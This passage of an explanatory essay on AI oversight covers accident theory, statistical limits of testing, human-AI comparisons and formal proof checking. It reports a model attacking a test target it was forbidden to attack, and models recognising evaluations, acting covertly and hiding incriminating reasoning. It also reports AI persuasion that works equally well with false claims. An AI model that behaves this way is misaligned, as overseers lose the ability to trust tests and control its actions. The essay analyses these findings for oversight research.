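People can also lose track of a system when they understand the science behind it perfectly well. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain systems are bound to have accidents of this kind because they combine two properties:

- **Interactive complexity.** Parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not expect and the operators cannot see.
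- **Tight coupling.** One event leads to the next so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to work out what is wrong.

Perrow thought that a nuclear power station was both complex and tightly coupled, and his main example was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By contrast, a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a timetabling mistake can usually wait a few days to be fixed, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple to understand.

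Early on 28 March 1979, pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to let it out, and the reactor shut down as designed. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel had gone out, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

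No instrument measured the water level in the reactor. Operators judged it from the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser, which was rising. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the tank. The operators had learned in training never to let that tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. About half of the core melted. The building contained most of the radioactive material, and later studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby.

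Engineers had known for more than a century that water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure drops. But the operators misunderstood what was happening in the plant that morning, as more than 100 alarms went off. Someone who understands a neural network's mathematics can be just as unable to tell what is happening when an AI agent starts to misbehave inside a company's computer system.

Perrow concluded that extra safety devices do not always help, because each one adds parts that can interact. He wanted to abandon nuclear power. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins disputed his reading of Three Mile Island, arguing that the accident was a familiar failure to pass on a lesson, which better management could have prevented. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the reactor's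 manufacturer had warned that this could uncover the core, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, since there is no agreed way to measure complexity and coupling independently of the accidents they are meant to explain.

Perrow called an accident "normal" if a system's design makes it likely to happen sooner or later, however rarely. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word differently, calling a technology "normal" if people can handle it with methods that worked before. A technology that is normal in their sense can still have accidents that are normal in Perrow's sense.

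Some of the controls they recommend follow Perrow's theory by adding slack. In the flash crash of 2010, an automatic mechanism paused trading in an important stock-index future for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. But slack adds expense and delay, and much of the commercial appeal of AI agents is that they act without waiting for anyone.

### What a run of clean tests can prove

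Testing from the outside needs no theory of how a system works, and simple mathematics shows how much it can establish. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. Then

chance of n trials without a failure = (1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set this chance at 5 per cent and solve for p:

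n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. If the rate were higher, 300 trials would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the tester needs 3,000 trials without a failure.

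The numbers become forbidding when failures must be very rare. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars are no worse, a company would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death:

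3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years if no one were killed. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years, to estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20 per cent.

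Injuries are far more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles. Under the same assumptions, about nine weeks of driving could be enough to show that the fleet injures people no more often than human drivers do. Testing is therefore a good way to control frequent, modest harms, but it works poorly for ruling out rare, severe ones. It can't be used at all for an irreversible catastrophe, because nobody can run the trials and count the failures.

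Learner drivers get a licence after a test that lasts less than an hour. Examiners can rely on such a short test because they already know a great deal about human drivers, including how much worse people drive without an examiner in the car. For a new kind of driver, nearly all the evidence has to come from the test itself.

A company can collect miles much faster once it has sold its cars. A million cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, would cover 275 million miles in ten days, but the public would bear the risk. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other ways to demonstrate safety, and that regulators need rules that can change as evidence comes in.

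Developers of AI agents face the same limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models attempted very difficult hacking exercises. OpenAI had also planted an easier target in the surrounding test equipment, which the models were not supposed to attack. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but if the test had 300 runs, Astra's true rate could still be nearly 1 per cent. At that rate, an agent that does a million such jobs could misbehave thousands of times. OpenAI cautions that the result does not establish how Astra would act elsewhere.

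The bound also assumes that the system stays the same, that the trials are independent, and that they resemble real use. A software update can change the system, and 300 versions of what is essentially one question are not independent trials. A widely used hospital tool shows what can happen when trials don't resemble real use.

### A warning tool that failed in a hospital

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and patients do better if treatment begins early. In 2018 the medical records software company Epic Systems released a tool that warned doctors which patients were likely to develop sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the tool against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

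Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The tool missed 1,709 of them, or 67 per cent, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, although it sent alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Only about one alert in eight was correct.

Epic had measured how often the tool scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. Random guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Epic reported 76 to 83 per cent, and the Michigan researchers found 63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes most of the gap to two of Epic's choices. Epic identified cases partly from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and it dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The tool learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already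 noticed. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little use to doctors. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Later evidence suggests that the one hospital's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 patients and put the figure at 65 per cent.

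Narayanan and Kapoor cite the case in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay as a reason why complex models spread slowly where safety is at stake. They point out that one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which comes too late to be useful. They write that such errors are hard to catch in complex models. But the first version of Epic's tool used penalised logistic regression, a fairly simple method that adds up weighted factors, much as Samuel's checkers program did. Outsiders struggled to inspect it mainly because Epic owned it and kept the details private. Its adoption was also not slow, since hundreds of hospitals bought it before anyone had published an independent test.

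Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than the first, and hospitals can adjust it using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions at four health systems. The new one did better at every site, with scores between 82 and 92 per cent. But when set to catch 60 per cent of cases, it still raised three to seven false alarms for every correct one. The study also left out some patients who fell ill within the first hour, up to 30 per cent of sepsis cases at one site.

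This supports London's argument, since the less readable model was more accurate. It also shows how slowly evidence changes practice, since more than 100 organisations still used the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

### Systems that recognise a test

Unlike the Volkswagen diesels, which had hidden software to detect emissions tests, the sepsis tool could not detect when it was being evaluated. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments and measured nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the permitted level. Language models can learn to recognize tests without anyone programming them to, because they train on a lot of text about AI and how people test it.

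A simple formula shows why this undermines the 3/n bound:

failure rate in use = a × (rate when the model takes the situation for a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

Here a is the share of real situations that the model mistakes for tests. Ten thousand tests without a failure put the first rate below 0.03 per cent. If the model recognised all of them as tests, they don't measure the second rate, which might be 5 per cent, and neither would another 10,000 of the same kind.

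In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published an experiment in which they trained the models o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. Across 26 kinds of test, o3 acted covertly in 0.4 per cent of runs, down from 13 per cent before the training. But the trained models' reasoning also more often contained remarks that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks and rarer when they strengthened them. Some of the improvement therefore came from the models recognising the test, though the researchers could not say how much.

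Later that month Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised when it was being tested (Fortune, 2025). In one test it wrote that it would prefer the evaluators to be honest about what was happening. Such a remark at least alerts the tester, but in February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use without making any such remark.

Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns inside Opus 4.6 that represent the idea of being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, chiefly going along with harmful instructions, while other tests changed little, according to the result the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic noted that the model may detect misuse partly by checking whether a request looks like a test. If so, the same check would protect users in real life, and suppressing it would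 exaggerate the danger. Apollo Research also examined Opus 4.6 and, according to a forum post by Ivanov, said it could not assess the model properly, partly because the model was strongly aware of being tested.

Counting a model's remarks about tests is a crude measure. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30 per cent more of these remarks than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model worded them. OpenAI calls a model's written reasoning about how people will grade, reward or monitor it *verbalized metagaming*. Counting remarks covers only what a model writes down, and Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down anything incriminating.

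A model can recognise a test without being deceitful, just as people drive more carefully when they see a police car without meaning any harm. But insurers also have records of how people drive when no police car is around. The nearest equivalent for AI is to replay real work, which contains fewer signs of an artificial test, as OpenAI did with its employees' programming tasks. However, a company can replay only situations that have already occurred, and these would not include a model's first chance to do something catastrophic.

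## At which intellectual tasks do AI systems now beat people?

In the spring of 2025 Epoch AI gave about 40 mathematicians and students 23 problems from FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics. They worked in eight teams for four and a half hours and could search the internet. OpenAI's model o4-mini solved 22 per cent of the problems, compared with 19 per cent for the average team. The eight teams together solved 35 per cent, counting every problem that at least one team solved.

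Whether AI beats people depends on whether it is compared with an average person, the best expert, a team, or people who use AI themselves. An employer who wants to replace a clerk will compare the software with an ordinary clerk. Average ability matters less for containing a dangerous technology, because a society can pick its best people, put them in teams and give them tools.

### People who use AI

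Narayanan and Kapoor think AI should be compared with people who use AI. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they deny that it is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than those people. Modern people are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools let them change the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor call this ability to alter one's surroundings *power*, and they would rather discuss power than intelligence. A chess program that beats every human player may have no power, while even a crude program has a good deal if it is permitted to sell a bank's shares.

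They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think people lose control only if capable systems also gain power, so they want to prevent that with measures such as limited permissions and monitoring. They think people who fear superintelligence have given up on keeping capable systems from gaining power and hope instead to make very powerful systems share human aims.

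The comparison with people who use AI has a weakness, which is that AI can hardly ever win it. Someone who copies the machine's answer does exactly as well as the machine. A more informative quantity is

what the person adds = result of person with AI − result of AI alone

If this is zero, the person keeps up with the machine without needing to understand anything. The comparison also assumes that the AI cooperates with the person, and overseers cannot count on help from a system that works against them.

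Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks, because many of these tasks have a high *irreducible error*, meaning mistakes that nobody could avoid because the world is partly random. They think people are already close to that limit in many fields, including forecasting and persuasion.

The AI Futures Project agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason why any should lie at the human level, because evolution did not select people for forecasting elections accurately. The group also notes that the apparent limit keeps moving. An observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, and one in 2010 would have thought the same of a few gifted amateurs. These arguments make it unlikely that people have reached the limit, but they don't show how far above human performance it lies. The group concedes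 that forecasting may be closer to its limit than most fields.

A 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues targets the argument that nobody can rank minds on a single scale. It uses the same reasoning to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a person, since size might mean height, weight or volume, even though a jumbo jet is larger than a person. The psychologist Steven Pinker defends a version of the argument. As Scott Alexander quotes him in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that he needs no finer definition. His reply doesn't refute Pinker's point about experiments, since a cleverer chemist still has to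 wait for the reaction. For containment, though, it is enough to know at which tasks AI beats people, and chess is an early and well-recorded case.

### Chess after 1997

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by three and a half games to two and a half. The next year Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a match in which both men could consult a computer. The machine was meant to prevent blunders and leave the players free to think about strategy.

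For some years, pairing people with computers worked well in chess. In 2005 a chess website held a tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Grandmasters entered with powerful computers, but two American amateurs won with three ordinary ones. They ran several programs at once and examined more closely the positions where the programs disagreed. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine could matter more than strength at chess.

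As the programs improved, the human partner had less and less to correct. Few proper matches have been held between mixed teams and programs alone, so nobody can say when the teams lost their advantage. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that a person in a mixed team "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI".

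They consider chess unusual because it rewards fast calculation, which most work doesn't. It also has fixed rules and a clear result within hours, and players can see the whole position. But the history of chess shows that a successful partnership between people and machines may be temporary. In 2005 an observer could reasonably have said that people using computers would always beat computers alone, but that advantage lasted perhaps another decade.

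### What the human partner adds

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside chess in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They analyzed 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that had measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

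How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment on sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. People who are better at the task can apparently also tell when to trust the AI, while weaker ones overrule it when it is right. People and AI together also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

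Those experiments mostly used systems much weaker than today's, and an average hides differences between people. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, used the prices on Polymarket, a betting site, to judge forecasts that people made with AI. Her pilot found that the value of working together depended on a particular, measurable kind of human skill. If larger studies confirm this, an institution could keep its advantage for longer by choosing overseers with that skill, though the number of such people would be limited.

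People might also catch up by learning from the machine. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tried this with AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess. They searched its internal activity for patterns that went with particular plans, and kept only those that were rare in human games and that a second program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters attempted puzzles based on these patterns and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four then did better on new puzzles of the same kind.

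Because there were four players and no comparison group, ordinary practice might explain part of the improvement. In a larger study of Go, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021 and found that their decisions became markedly better and more original after a program beat the world's best players in 2016. So people can learn from a stronger machine, but the best Go players still lose to the programs they learned from.

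### Forecasting

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple software. The prediction looked safe at the time because the best human forecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock named *superforecasters*, can predict events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters can 60 days ahead.

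On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and its questions included the price of crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat systems from four firms that had raised more than $15 million between them.

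This doesn't meet the wording of the prediction. Anyone could enter, so the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and they did not compete as a team. Not all the questions were geopolitical, either. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing firms, calls such wins "exhibition results". It adds that top human forecasters already use AI for research. If many of the people in the cup did so, the machines beat some of the people Narayanan and Kapoor consider the right comparison.

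A closer test comes from Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the cup. Between January and April 2026 it set a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, on 99 questions, and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. On a yes-or-no question, the comparison works like this:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

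Both probabilities are the ones given to the outcome that occurred. If the bots give an event a 60 per cent chance, the professionals give it 80 per cent, and it happens, the bots score −29. The table shows the average score in each round so far, with earlier figures from *AI forecasting in 2026*.

| Round | Bots' average score | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
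| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did, and −1.3 means about 1 per cent less. The professionals still won, but by a margin that luck could explain. They had the better forecast on 64 per cent of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins when they did win. Ranked individually, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

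Results are similar on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute, which runs the benchmark, cautions that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

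Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, criticized this comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the superforecasters of 2024 had worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, whereas its own teams discuss and revise theirs. The firm also suspects that AI systems copy the betting markets. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994, out of a maximum of 1, with the market prices it was shown. Before the American central bank's meeting in September 2025, the firm's forecasters were certain of an interest-rate cut, while the markets put the chance in the low 90s and an AI system put it below 90%. The cut came, but one correct forecast is hardly evidence of a general advantage. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about teams is fair. Its claim that the professionals on Metaculus lead "by a large margin" no longer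 holds after the spring round.

The prediction has therefore held so far, but only just. AI has caught up with trained people but has not clearly passed them. The most successful bot in the spring tournament relied partly on GPT-5, and much stronger models have appeared since. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn, which may settle the question.

Even a clear win for AI would cover only some kinds of forecast. Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that AI systems did significantly worse about a year ago on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Policymakers need answers to such questions. Nobody has properly tested AI forecasts over decades, and both people and machines have repeatedly underestimated the progress of AI itself.

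It is also unknown how much forecasting can improve beyond the best forecasters. Weather forecasts become no better than chance after about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic, and political forecasts may have a similar limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* argues that dramatic gains are unlikely but that the evidence allows for ordinary ones. If that is right, an AI might become the world's best forecaster and still fail to predict most wars.

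### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". This prediction matters because a system that can talk people into things has a way to turn capability into power. They themselves write that control becomes much easier if the fear of superhuman persuasion proves unfounded.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, most of them on political opinions, with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

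AI changed opinions more than each group of people it was compared with. It beat members of the public by 8.2 points, professional fundraisers by 5.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. When the researchers estimated each person's persuasiveness separately, no one scored higher than the AI.

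The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards the debaters made more factual claims but were not significantly more persuasive. Unlike Schut's grandmasters, they couldn't reproduce what the machine did better even after seeing it, probably because they couldn't type fast enough. The AI wrote 294 words at a time with almost no delay, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to about the same length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

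Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded that people are slow but thought this irrelevant in most areas, since few tasks call for rapid calculation. Speed turns out to help in conversation, because facts persuade and a fast writer can include more of them. A defender could answer that a debater who used an AI to draft the messages would have done as well as the AI. That is surely true, but the debater would then add as little as a human partner now adds to a chess program.

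False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

In the last experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 fundraisers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, compared with an unrelated chat.

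People may sensibly want to give a few pence to a children's charity, so these donations are poor evidence that AI can make anyone act against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had raised this objection before this result, in their 2025 essay, when they discounted an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus because people often donate voluntarily. Their prediction, as worded, has not been tested and may never be, because no ethics committee would approve an experiment in which an AI tries to talk people into ruining themselves. The best evidence might eventually come from fraud, if the police could compare the victims of AI-run swindles with those of human-run ones.

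Their reason for the prediction has held up less well. They thought people were already near the limit of what persuasion can achieve, but the AI moved opinions much further than some of the best debaters in the world. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new gift. A single conversation with a stranger evidently gives an AI little lasting influence. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on people who talk to the same chatbot every day, as many now do.

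### Mathematics and long tasks

The largest gains are in mathematics. Tier 4 of the benchmark FrontierMath contains problems that can take specialists weeks to solve. According to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of them when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores can no longer distinguish between strong models.

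The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch AI found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 in Tier 4 with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and had access to many of the solutions, though it agreed not to train on them. Neither the corrections nor OpenAI's access comes close to explaining a rise from 5 to nearly 98 per cent. A more serious limitation is that somebody chose each problem in advance and made sure it had a definite answer that a computer could check, whereas research mathematicians also have to find questions worth asking.

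METR, the non-profit group that tests AI models, measures something closer to a day's work. It times skilled people on several hundred tasks, mostly in software, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the horizon at about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours. It has since corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to a fifth, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

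A model with a horizon of 16 hours fails about half the time on tasks that take a person two working days, which is too often for it to replace an employee for that long. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for success half the time, but only 27 minutes for success 80 per cent of the time. On the curve that fits those two figures, the model would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That last figure is very rough, because a few faulty tasks could distort the curve so far from its middle, but it shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises.

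In *Towards a science of AI agent reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan measured whether agents give the same result when they repeat a task, cope with small changes in it, and predict when they are likely to fail. They found that reliability had improved much less than ability. OpenAI's own figures are consistent with this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

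Research without a known answer is harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor's page of essays, in *At a glance*, lists their August account of two such case studies as "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Two cases are too few to support so general a title. Good conferences also reject most papers written by people, and researchers may be harsh when they judge another answer to their own question. Still, experts were clearly ahead at this task in the summer of 2026, and the forecast of an intelligence explosion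 depends on AI systems being able to do it.

Unreliability matters little when a computer can recognise a right answer, as it can for a FrontierMath problem or a program with good tests. A model that succeeds half the time has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, and software can discard the failures. But five attempts at a research paper or an economic policy produce five plausible answers, and someone still has to know which is right.

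## Can people check work they could not do themselves?

Recognising a right answer is often much easier than finding one. The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding them by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on takes 23 divisions, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The difference grows enormously with the size of the number. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number, RSA-250, a computation that would have taken one processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can multiply the two factors in far less than a second.

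People who can reject a machine's wrong answers can keep control of it even if it outperforms them. But this works only if the answers are easy to check and people check them before anyone acts on them.

Most mathematicians believe that finding a solution is harder in general than checking one, but nobody has proved it. A stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, implies that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size, even though a solution is quick to check. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had disproved this hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. If the disproof is right, solving these puzzles is easier than experts assumed, but it could still be far harder than checking a solution.

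People may also be able to check one answer but not its opposite. An AI system that reports a flaw in a program can supply an input that makes the program crash, and anyone can try it. But no single test can confirm a report that the program has no flaws. Claims that something is safe are usually of this second kind.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees at a leading journal could not certify the whole proof after years of review. So Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it, and he and a large team completed the check in 2014.

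Many mathematicians now use a programming language called Lean to check proofs. The author writes the statement and every step of the proof in Lean, and a small program, the kernel, checks that each step follows by fixed rules from axioms or earlier steps. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how many bad ideas they tried first. A bug in the kernel could let an invalid proof through, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. The same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out.

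On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Only about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version of the proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

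The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof. It also revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors, some perhaps serious, among the proofs that have no Lean version. Experts have to check those by reading them, and some of the papers are hard to read. One mathematician could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, a colleague of his told The Conversation, according to Infobae.

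OpenAI had already found that informal checks can be unreliable. In February 2026 it attempted ten research problems that experts had set as a challenge. It wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such work is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI had been confident of one proof that turned out to be wrong.

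People can accept a formal proof even if it is too long for anyone to read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with help from Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later. The length of the code matters little, because people can read the few lines that state the hypothesis and leave the rest to the checker.

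### Proving the wrong statement

People still have to check that the statement in the code is the one they meant. Suppose somebody wants a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, as 11 and 13 do. Nobody has proved this. If they write "at most 2" by mistake, the statement becomes trivial, because a prime paired with itself differs by 0 and there are infinitely many primes. The kernel would correctly accept a short proof of it. Software has the same problem, since a program that refuses every payment satisfies the rule that no account may be overdrawn.

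In September 2026 OpenAI announced its best-known result, a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time. It consisted of a written paper and several hundred thousand lines of Lean code. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the mathematical community ran the code through checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed. But mathematicians still argue about whether the result answers the original question.

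A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then compared the code with the paper, and reports in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that they differ. In several places, the code puts stronger conditions than the paper does on how fast certain quantities may change. Lean's check therefore covers the code but not the paper. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a valid solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, mathematicians who read the paper to learn why the result is true may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

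A proof checker also does not show whether a result is new. In one case, GPT-6 Astra's key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American.

### Work without an answer key

Suppose a government asks an AI system for a 20-year plan to revive a declining region. Officials can check the arithmetic and look up the sources. But they will learn whether the plan works only after much of the 20 years has passed, and even then they won't know how the region would have fared without it. They may also disagree about what counts as a revival.

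Military strategy is even harder to check, because a real trial may be too destructive to consider. Wiener noted in 1960 that nobody could program a machine for nuclear war from actual experience, because enough of that experience "would probably see humanity already wiped out". A claim that an AI system will remain safe for decades is hard to check both because the evidence arrives late and because a failure that disproved it might kill everyone.

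When people have no proper way to check a plan, they tend to judge it by how convincing it sounds. This is unreliable, since false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones in Hackenburg's experiments.

### Debate and weak supervisors

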